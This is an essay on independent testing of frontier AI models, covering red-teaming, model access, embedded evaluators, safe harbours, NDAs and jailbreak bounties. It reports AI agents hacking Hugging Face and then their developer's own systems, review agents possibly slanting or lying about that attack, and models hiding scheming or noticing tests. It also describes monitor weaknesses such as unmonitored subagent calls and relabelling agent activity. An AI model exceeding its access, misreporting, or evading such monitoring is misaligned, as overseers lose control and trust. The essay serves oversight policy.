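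Compliance checks are still worth having. An auditor who reads incident logs may discover that a filter was off for a month, which a red team working through the public product could easily miss. The auditor may also be the only person who checks whether the company fixed what its last red team found. *Frontier AI Auditing* would combine the two by making active attacks a core part of any audit that covers security or misuse. The paper bases this on penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to break into its systems. They often find serious holes that a checklist missed.

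A law could require the same thing by setting a minimum number of hours for open-ended testing. The auditor would choose the targets and have to report how the time was spent. Payment terms would need to allow for this kind of testing. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying evaluators for following an approved plan and giving reasons for any changes. That suits planned tests, but a red-teamer who notices something strange may need to abandon the plan. Setting aside a third of the hours for unplanned work would let the tester investigate without risking the fee.

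## Model access and legal protection

Even an evaluation organisation with secure funding can't test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. The developer also decides when testing starts, how long it lasts, how many prompts each tester can send and how much information testers get about the model. The evaluators' voluntary standard, AEF-1, calls for enough access to carry out the evaluation, but a developer that disliked an evaluator's last report can give it less access next time without cutting its pay.

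### Less time and shared connections

Testers complained about these limits in July 2026. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some had only days to study a model before its release, instead of the weeks they used to have. Researchers also often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage cap. Axios doesn't say how many testers reported this or which developers were involved. Very short tests weren't new, however. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

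Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies share their private models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." Chan thought this was why testing times were short and access was limited. Even an evaluator who takes no money from the developer can soften a report for fear of losing access to the next model, just as a paid evaluator can for fear of losing a contract.

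Usage caps hinder testers most when they are looking for rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one in every 1,000 long tasks, and the developer allows 200 test runs a day. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.999^*n*.

| Who uses the 200 daily runs | Chance in 5 working days | Chance in 20 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Four testers, with 50 runs each | 22% | 63% |
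| One tester | 63% | 98% |

A tester with five days on a shared connection would probably miss the behaviour and honestly report finding nothing. The four testers together would do as well as one tester with the whole allowance, but only if they ran the same test and could share their results.

Testers also spend part of a short test setting up. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, find mistakes in their own software and rerun tests that give odd results. Charnock and colleagues point out that this reduces false alarms as well as missed dangers, so developers benefit too.

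Money solves only some of evaluators' problems. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test based on serious unpublished flaws, and that EquiStamp would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each one. A well-funded evaluator could afford several, but they would be of little use if the developer allowed only three days with the model.

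### What deeper access adds

Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels and pair each with more information about the model, such as its training data, its safeguards and the developer's own test results.

| Level | What the tester can do | What it adds | Main security cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Finds jailbreaks and many dangerous abilities | Low |
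| Grey-box | Also see some internal data, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | More precise measurements | A tester could work out the model's size and parts of its design |
| White-box | Examine all of the model's internal activity and retrain it | The best chance of finding abilities that prompts alone don't reveal | Someone could tamper with the model or steal it |

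Black-box access can be more useful if the developer provides a version without safeguards or shares the model's written reasoning. When an ordinary chatbot refuses to design a virus, the tester can't easily tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards blocked the answer, and either kind of extra access can help settle this. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, and that white-box access is more appropriate when a model is far more capable than the last one or when the release decision depends on the test.

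However, even complete access to a finished model doesn't show testers how the developer trained it or how its staff use it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this matters. Some of the worst risks can arise inside the company long before release, many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo would gain work from deeper access, but there is independent evidence for at least the first reason. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during OpenAI's internal testing. A test of the finished model just before its release would have come too late to prevent this.

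Training can also hide evidence of scheming, which means pretending to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes how signs of scheming might appear partway through training and then disappear. The model may have stopped scheming or just stopped writing down its plans, and a tester with versions saved during training could investigate which was more likely. The same paper cites a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A tester with only the final model could measure the final rate, but wouldn't know when the increase happened or what caused it.

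Developers have reasonable security concerns about outside access. An evaluator that works for several developers could accidentally carry one company's methods to another, and it may be easier to steal from than the developers themselves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later searched its public systems for weaknesses. The key only worked for public models, and METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive in either incident. A stolen key to an unreleased model without safeguards would be much more serious.

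Deeper access also takes time from engineers, lawyers and security staff, but developers already do much of the same work whenever they hire someone. An employee may later leave for a competitor, so an outside evaluator who agrees not to join one for a year could pose less risk to the company's secrets than some of its own staff.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. This can be safer than sending them sensitive material, because the developer can provide the laptops, record what evaluators open and stop them from taking files away. Evaluators can also ask an engineer how a system works and then check the answer.

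METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. Anthropic quickly dealt with some of the serious ones. But the pilot covered only part of the monitoring, and the two organisations had only tentative plans for another visit. METR's public report didn't describe any formal way to escalate a concern if Anthropic had refused to act.

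The second assessment followed the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back twice to clear up questions about the data and give them more complete records. METR thought the return visits greatly improved the report, which suggests that two days would have been far too few.

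OpenAI decided which questions and dates the investigators could cover. They couldn't look into the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, how OpenAI had handled the incident or what it planned to change. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that they couldn't send prompts to the main model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the investigators' 91-page report came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's account before publication or checked its claims, though a reader might have taken the shared release date as an endorsement.

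The three investigators had more than 1,000 very long records to read, so they gave much of the work to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the agents reading the records made mistakes and sometimes described the attackers' behaviour too favourably, and it couldn't rule out that these agents had lied.

METR took no payment, as usual, but used about $400,000 of free model credits. It depends on good relations with companies and didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It acknowledged that these concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. METR felt the pressure Chan described despite having plenty of money from other sources.

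### What company heads have promised

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside reviewers "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators employee-like access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore what they find.

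Anthropic began giving a METR team this access in October. It is also working with SecureBio and is in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. In a second exercise, one person each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks at OpenAI testing how it monitors its internal agents.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said the four organisations would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", based on what each evaluation needs (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise.

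It seems fair to criticize arrangements that make outside evaluators renegotiate their access before following up something strange, since employees can usually do so without renegotiating their jobs. But most employees can't open every file either. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sensibly proposes that evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and that if they ask for more, the developer should either provide it or give a specific reason for refusing.

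The new assessments are much larger than the earlier ones. METR's first visit to Anthropic took about 15 working days of one person's time, and the Hugging Face investigation took about 18 days of work by three people. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, or roughly 500 days of work if all of them are full-time. METR can set its own priorities when it examines OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, but OpenAI will choose the run and agree on the access and resources.

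Goodfire's role is less clearly independent. Its researchers will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's staff improve them. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire turned down. The work could be very useful, but it shouldn't count as an audit.

### Continuous presence without capture

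The findings of a three-week visit soon go out of date because developers constantly change their models, tools and monitoring. A developer that chooses the dates can also invite evaluators when it expects a good result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore recommends a continuous presence, which would also let evaluators check that fixes still work months later. Where that isn't possible, the paper recommends regular visits, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes. Unannounced visits would make it harder for a developer to tidy up beforehand, but someone would still need to arrange laptops and security checks in advance.

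Other industries have inspectors on site. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two at each power plant, and a federal bank regulator has staff at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. However, these inspectors work for agencies with legal powers. An evaluator that is present only because the developer allows it has more reason to avoid conflict with the developer.

Someone who works beside a developer's safety team for a year will learn which documents matter and whom to ask about them. They may also make friends there, start to share the team's assumptions, or hope for a job. There are several ways to limit these effects.

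**Rotation** means moving evaluators to another assignment after a set period. If a newcomer needs six weeks to learn a developer's systems, evaluators who move every year spend about 12% of their time learning, and those who move every six months spend 23%. Replacing half the team at a time would preserve some knowledge. Teams of six at six developers would require 36 evaluators, or 72 if each person spent every second year away from embedded work, which is a lot for a field that had only a few hundred full-time testers in January 2026. A less demanding option is for colleagues who don't work at the developer to review the team's findings regularly.

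**Cooling-off periods** make evaluators wait before they join a developer they have assessed. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they examined, and senior auditors face a similar wait before taking certain top financial jobs at a client. The wait makes evaluators less tempted to please a future employer. If it also covers the developer's competitors, it protects the developer's secrets. But a researcher who could earn $300,000 more a year at a developer would lose that much by waiting a year, so strict rules could put good people off evaluation. Evaluation organisations could limit the rule to people who lead or write assessments, or pay evaluators during the wait.

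**Conflict disclosure** costs much less. American audit firms must describe in writing any relationship that could reasonably affect their independence, before they accept a client and every year afterwards. An AI evaluator could similarly disclose that two team members used to work for the developer, or that one has applied for a job there. Banning everyone with such connections would exclude too many of the people who understand the systems. But disclosure doesn't remove a conflict, so it works best alongside rotation or outside review.

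None of these measures stops a developer from ending the arrangement after a bad report. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering finding. Many signatories work for organisations that could do these assessments, so they have an interest in the terms, but the demand is reasonable. A developer could meet it by signing a fixed two-year agreement that it could end early only for a security breach or other serious misconduct, with someone outside the company deciding any dispute.

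The letter also asks developers to give several evaluation organisations access and let them explain where they disagree. This would give a developer less reason to punish a single critic, because others might report the same problem.

### Testing without a contract

Most people who test AI models will never work inside a developer, so they use public products under the same terms of service as everyone else. Those terms can prohibit much of what a tester needs to do. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets give bans on "reverse engineering" and automatic data collection as examples. A researcher who sends a chatbot 5,000 prompts and saves the answers might break both rules without harming anyone.

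The most immediate risk to a tester is losing their account. Developers use automated systems to detect people who repeatedly ask about weapons or try to get past safeguards, as testers do. A banned tester may be unable to finish the study or check whether the developer has fixed the problem they found. If they use the same account for other work, the ban could interrupt that work too.

Legal action is probably less likely but could do far more damage. Computer-misuse laws punish people who enter systems without permission, and a tester who breaks the terms of service may worry that a company or prosecutor will say they no longer had permission. US copyright law also restricts breaking technical locks on protected material, which can include software, and a tester may not know whether a model's safeguards count as such a lock. Whether the testing is legal can depend on the country and the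 facts. A large company can ask its lawyers about these risks, but a student who has found a worrying flaw may decide not to report it.

### Legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre and others proposed two kinds of protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). In a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to take legal action against good-faith, public-interest safety research. In a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend researchers' accounts for that research. Testers need both, because a developer that offers only one can still either sue them or suspend their accounts.

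According to the proposal, the access programmes that some developers run for researchers are an inadequate substitute for a safe harbour because they have too little money, represent too few communities and aren't independent of the company's interests. A safe harbour would protect people the developer hadn't chosen.

The main difficulty is telling researchers from attackers. If a developer had to keep an account open whenever its owner claimed to be doing research, criminals would make the same claim. The developer could require testers to register first, but if it decided who could register, it could exclude its critics. A university or another outside body could handle registration instead, and the developer could still pause an account in an emergency as long as it offered a quick appeal. If the developer temporarily suspended an unregistered user, a person could review the evidence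 before the suspension became permanent.

The main barriers need different remedies:

| Barrier | What the developer can do | What it can't promise alone |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Add an exception for good-faith testing | That other companies involved, such as a cloud provider, will do the same |
| Account bans | Protect registered testers and offer appeals | That its automated systems will never make a mistake |
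| Computer-misuse law | State that the testing has its permission, and agree not to sue | That a prosecutor will never bring charges |
| Copyright law | Agree not to sue over its own material | That other copyright owners won't sue |

For ordinary software, the US cybersecurity agency CISA already advises organisations to treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised and to promise not to take legal action. Governments can provide legal protections that companies can't. Cohen and Sherrets report that HackerOne has supported a copyright exemption for good-faith AI research. It has also urged the US Department of Justice to extend its protections for security researchers to people who test AI.

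*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also recommends safe harbours for outside evaluators, as a way to learn more than developers choose to disclose. The state's governor had asked for expert advice on AI policy, but the report doesn't bind the state or any company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends putting a safe harbour into contracts with embedded evaluators, along with any whistleblowing rights they have by law. That would help people who already have an agreement with the developer, but not uninvited testers.

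A bug bounty permits only testing within its scope. Since OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, a member of the public who finds one can't assume that the bounty's rules protect them. OpenAI could protect these testers by authorising good-faith jailbreak testing even when it doesn't pay for the results.

### Who gets left out

A few organisations have received most of the deepest access so far. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, while most other researchers are limited to public products or tasks designed by others.

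In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of control over a test. One covers its design, including what counts as harm and how to score the answers. The other covers what the test needs to run, such as computing, data, money and access to the model. They studied this division in 12 African projects and in three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes.

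In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and impersonation, translated material into Kiswahili and helped analyse the results. Kenya had a larger role than in earlier exercises, where it mainly labelled data, and its staff co-authored the report. However, Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models, so a Kenyan researcher who noticed a strange answer might have had to ask someone in another country to try a second prompt.

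In the African projects, people who designed a test without controlling the resources it ran on were at most partly independent. This partly reflects the study's definition of independence, which includes being able to run a test and keep it going. The sample is also small, and missing documents don't prove that a country lacked control. Still, the study usefully distinguishes grants from free credits. Adan and colleagues treat a grant as the evaluator's own resource for as long as it lasts, but credits as only partial control because the company can withdraw them. METR's $400,000 of credits from OpenAI would therefore count as partial control.

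Lack of money is part of the problem. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power. But money alone wouldn't give a Kenyan institute access to an unreleased model. Wealthy members of the network don't always have full control over their tests either. The EU's AI Office, for example, ran tests that others had designed.

The tests are also weaker, because a team in London may not know which frauds are common in Nairobi. A developer could give a Kenyan team its own access to the model for one year, with a set amount of credit that the developer couldn't revoke over the team's findings. The team could then choose its own questions and repeat the test when the next model came out.

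### Ways to allocate access

Developers can't give everyone deep access to an unreleased model. Somebody has to choose, and there are three main ways to do it:

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses | Quick, and the developer can check each tester's security | It can exclude critics or offer them worse terms |
| An independent panel chooses | An evaluator can criticise one developer without risking its place | The panel may favour well-known organisations |
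| The law gives qualified evaluators a right to access | A developer can't simply refuse | Disputes about the details could take longer than the test |

Letting the developer decide who gets access works well for trying out new testing methods. METR's first assessment at Anthropic might have taken years to arrange if everyone had waited for a law. But this arrangement also pressures testers to please the developer, and neither rotating testers nor funding them independently removes that pressure.

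An independent panel could choose which evaluators get access, much as expert panels choose which astronomers' proposals get time on large telescopes. Each developer would promise a fixed amount of access, such as 12 places in its offices and a million test runs a year, and evaluators would apply to the panel for a share. Kalkar and colleagues' proposed funding committee could award both grants and access, so that an evaluator wouldn't win a grant and then be refused access by the developer. Like the fund, the panel should reserve a share for newcomers, and also for languages that existing teams don't cover.

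Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a legal requirement that each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. It also proposes that governments and industry make sure evaluators have funding and sufficient access. These measures would guarantee that at least one outside evaluator gets access to each developer's models, but if the developer chose the evaluator, as it can choose its auditor under the Illinois law, it could still turn away its toughest critic.

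A right to access would also have to be specific. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain what this means in practice. A developer could claim a week of prompting was appropriate, while an evaluator could ask for a month with the model's internals, and the model might be obsolete before they agreed. The law could set a minimum number of days and test runs for each level of access, and let a regulator raise those minimums for unusually capable models.

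Even a strong legal right would have limits. International nuclear inspectors have far more authority than AI evaluators, but each inspector still needs the inspected country's consent, partly to protect industrial secrets. AI developers could reasonably have a limited right to object, as Kalkar and colleagues propose for funded evaluations.

The best method depends on the kind of access. Anyone should be able to test a released product in good faith under a safe harbour, without being selected. A panel is better suited to sharing out early versions and test runs, because many teams could use them well. A legal right makes the most sense for the few organisations that work inside a developer, since they are the most likely to find something the developer would prefer to keep quiet and the easiest for it to remove.

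## What NDAs keep from the public and from other testers

Testers who get special access to a model usually have to sign an NDA first. One NDA can cover six different things: technical details of the model, dangerous content it produced, a flaw the tester found, the overall result of the test, who paid for the work, and the agreement itself. Developers have strong reasons to keep only some of these secret, but a broadly worded NDA covers them all.

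### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first tester to find a single prompt that would make GPT-5.5 answer all five biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. It could also choose to pay smaller amounts for partial successes. Testers had to use the model in Codex Desktop, an app for OpenAI's coding agent. Applications were open from 23 April to 22 June 2026. OpenAI invited people from a list of trusted biology red-teamers and vetted anyone else who applied.

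The NDA covered all prompts, completions (the model's answers), findings and communications. Because communications are covered, if OpenAI replies to a jailbreak report that it's a duplicate or that it doesn't plan a fix, the tester can't publish the reply. "Findings" presumably includes a failure to find anything, so a tester who spent 200 hours on the model without success may not be free to say so.

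The published terms don't require OpenAI to announce whether anybody won, how many people tried or what it fixed afterwards. Without an announcement, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI paid the prize or nobody claimed it.

OpenAI has been more open about a similar result, announcing the UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreak of the same model without printing the prompt. Anthropic and HackerOne have published participation figures and results for Anthropic's bounty and contest. These disclosures gave attackers little help, so OpenAI could safely publish the same kind of figures for its biology bounty.

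### Testing the case for secrecy

The strongest reason for secrecy is that someone could misuse a flaw before the developer fixes it. A working jailbreak for biology questions could help a person make a weapon, and the developer may need weeks to retrain the model or adjust its filters. The exact prompt should probably stay secret even after that, because a small change might make it work again and it might work on another company's model. The dangerous answers should stay secret indefinitely, because a recipe for a toxin is just as useful after the model is fixed.

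This reason is much weaker for results. Attackers who heard that somebody got past the safeguards in May would learn that trying is worthwhile, which may justify a short delay in publishing, but they wouldn't learn how to do it.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), similarly recommends openness by default, with exceptions for dangerous datasets, attack methods, and test questions that could end up in a later model's training data. Evaluators who withhold a dataset should still explain how they built and checked it, perhaps with invented examples. The post also distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. A good reason to withhold something from the public often doesn't apply to trusted bodies.

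Protecting trade secrets is another legitimate reason for secrecy. Anthropic cites information about computing and training as examples of what it can't share publicly. A competitor that learned which training methods worked could save months of research, and if faster progress is itself dangerous, the public might be worse off too. But this argument always favours the developer's commercial interests, so outsiders have to trust that the developer is sincere. It also applies only to details of the model and the company. A finding that the model helps novices with dangerous biology isn't a trade secret, although a developer might lose sales if people knew about it.

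Developers can also argue that they'll give outsiders less access if they can't control what those outsiders publish. This is a real constraint, but it would justify hiding anything, including a bad result, so it can't show that a particular secret is worth keeping. Developers have also accepted more openness than this argument implies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that four of them let METR publish its spring risk report without their approval.

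| What an NDA may cover | Best reason to keep it secret | What the tester could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Competitors could copy them | What access the tester had |
| Dangerous content | It could help someone cause serious harm | The subject, and how an expert rated the answers |
| The flaw | Attackers could use it before a fix | Its general type, after a delay |
| The test result | The developer needs a little time to check it and respond | Whether testers succeeded and how hard they tried |
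| The funding | An exact fee might weaken the evaluator in other negotiations | Who paid, and roughly how much |
| The agreement | Test dates could reveal a planned release | The main terms, once the model is out |

Evaluators keep some of these secrets themselves. METR (2026) has six levels of confidentiality for its information, covering its funding and relationships with developers as well as its access to models. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes sense before a release, when even a casual remark about a test could reveal a company's plans, but there is much less to protect once the model is on sale.

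### Found, fixed or ignored

When an NDA covers everything, outsiders can't tell whether testers found a serious flaw, whether the developer fixed it, or whether it decided that a fix would cost too much. METR's first visit to Anthropic shows what outsiders can learn when testers publish such details. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that METR found a bug that left calls to subagents (helpers that an AI agent starts) unmonitored, and that Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. METR also described how changing one setting could relabel an agent's activity so that the monitoring system missed it.

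Secrecy also lets a developer publish only its flattering results. Take the earlier example, in which a model has a 50% chance of containing a serious weakness and a careful search finds such a weakness 80% of the time. A search that finds nothing lowers the chance to 17%. Now suppose the developer hires five teams under NDAs and publishes one report that found nothing. If the weakness exists, the chance that at least one team misses it is

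1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

so the chance that the weakness exists, given that the developer has a clean report to publish, is

(0.5 × 0.67) / (0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5) ≈ 40%

Readers who think there was only one search would estimate it at 17%. The team that published its report could be honest and unaware of the other four searches.

There's little public evidence on how often developers publish outside test results selectively, partly because the contracts are secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that developers usually grant deep access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and outcome of an assessment. A public list of every outside test a developer commissions, with dates and the tester's name, would make selective publication much easier to notice. Medical researchers already register clinical trials in advance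 for the same reason.

### The FrontierMath dispute

An agreement can also hide who paid for a test. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support only after that announcement.

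In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, explained on the forum LessWrong that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funding until around the launch of o3, and from disclosing that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Besiroglu called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see.

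No one has shown that OpenAI broke this promise. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. But Epoch used an updated set of problems, the released model differed from the one OpenAI had announced, and OpenAI may have given its version more computing power. The funding could easily have had no effect on either Epoch's score or OpenAI's.

But the secrecy still did damage, because mathematicians couldn't decide whether to help a particular company, and readers in December couldn't take OpenAI's access into account when judging its announcement. The usual reasons for secrecy don't apply very well here. Naming OpenAI as the funder wouldn't have helped anyone misuse a model or copy its design. OpenAI may have wanted to hide its interest in mathematics from competitors, but that interest wasn't surprising for an AI company.

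The contract terms used for FrontierMath, which measures ability, would do more harm in a safety test. If a developer secretly paid for a set of dangerous biology questions and had the answers in advance, it could train the model to refuse those questions without making it refuse similar ones. ISED recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer alongside their results. An NDA that forbids this disclosure makes every other conflict-of-interest rule much harder to apply.

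### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

When a report is redacted, readers know that an assessment took place and what it concluded but can't see much of the evidence. On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

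METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement, based on benchmark scores, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

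Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It also disclosed that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing between safety and improving its models' abilities. METR reported that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had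 reviewed that person's work.

These disclosures help readers decide how much to trust METR, but they can't replace the evidence. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about how to combine it. Another careful group could have read the same documents and reached a different number.

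Financial auditors also keep most of their evidence confidential, and investors accept this because accounting has settled rules. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that research on losing control of AI has no comparable rules. Companies don't make standardised claims about this risk that someone could check, and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. If the method is in dispute, an outside expert's verdict is worth much less without the reasoning and data behind it.

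### What confidential access revealed

METR's access revealed something the public couldn't have found alone. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in its private report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97.

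The public wording was technically consistent with the private estimate, but "roughly two" would have been much more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report would have had little basis for saying so.

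The number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a developer is. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under harsher terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal report, so they had far less confidential information to reveal. For an earlier review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had an intermediate level of access. It received a version with five passages that were missing from the public one, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.

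Anthropic has also refused to show legislators the missing evidence from the November assessment. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked for the unredacted report on 27 November. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December that the material was too commercially sensitive to provide. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

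Byrne (2026) answered the same day and asked for a confidential copy of the report by 11 December. The request was reasonable, because Anthropic's stated concern was that other developers would benefit, and they wouldn't if the committee kept the report confidential. Anthropic could fairly worry about leaks, since committee members and staff may have little experience of protecting such material. It could avoid much of that risk by letting a few members read the report at its London office without taking copies.

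### What testers can't tell one another

NDAs also make testers less efficient. Suppose 20 testers in a private programme each spend ten hours on the same approach, which doesn't work. Some repetition is useful because a model's answers vary, but if 20 hours would have been enough to rule the approach out, the other 180 were largely wasted. At $100 an hour, that's $18,000 of work, or almost three-quarters of the biology bounty's top prize. The developer doesn't pay for those hours, so it has little reason to prevent the waste.

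A developer could let everyone who has signed the NDA see a shared list of failed approaches without revealing it to the public. This might not work well if only the first successful tester gets $25,000, because a tester who has ruled out a popular idea benefits when competitors waste a week on it. Paying a small amount for each well-documented failure would help, as would paying testers for their time.

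The public loses more when a flaw affects several companies. Suppose someone finds a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 under OpenAI's NDA and suspects that it also works on Claude and Gemini. The prompt is confidential, so the tester can't send it to Anthropic or Google without OpenAI's permission. If the tester is right, both companies remain exposed until someone else finds the same jailbreak, and that person may be an attacker. OpenAI loses nothing directly by staying silent, and might even benefit if a competitor is publicly embarrassed.

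### One report for every affected company

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes a way to report such flaws to everyone who needs to know. Longpre models it on existing systems for reporting flaws in ordinary software.

The first part of the proposal is a standard form for reporting flaws. A completed form gives the recipient the information needed to reproduce the flaw, judge its urgency and pass it to the right staff. A consistent format also makes duplicate reports easier to spot, and testers who report to several companies don't have to learn a different form for each.

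The second part is a shared channel that sends the report to everyone who can help fix the problem. A report of a universal jailbreak might go to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. If someone has poisoned a model's training data, the report might also go to the data's supplier and to companies such as Cursor and Perplexity that build products on other companies' models. The finder only has to report the flaw once, and a small company that nobody would have thought to contact still gets a warning.

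Sending each report to more companies through the channel would increase the chance of a leak. If each of six companies has an independent 2% chance of leaking a report, there is an 11% chance that at least one of them will (1 − 0.98⁶). Companies also fix problems at different speeds. If nobody can publish until they have all finished, the public has to wait for the slowest, but if the channel publishes once the fastest has finished, the other companies' users are at risk. The best compromise is to set a publication deadline in advance and withhold the working prompt even after it passes.

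Longpre's proposal mainly helps people who test public products and haven't agreed to keep their findings confidential. A tester under an NDA could report a flaw through a shared channel only if the NDA allowed it. A developer could easily add that exception to its agreements, and it would benefit whenever testers working for its competitors reported flaws through the channel.

### Four degrees of disclosure

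*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* distinguishes four degrees of public disclosure for reviews inside a company. They apply just as well to other kinds of outside testing:

| Degree | What the public learns | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
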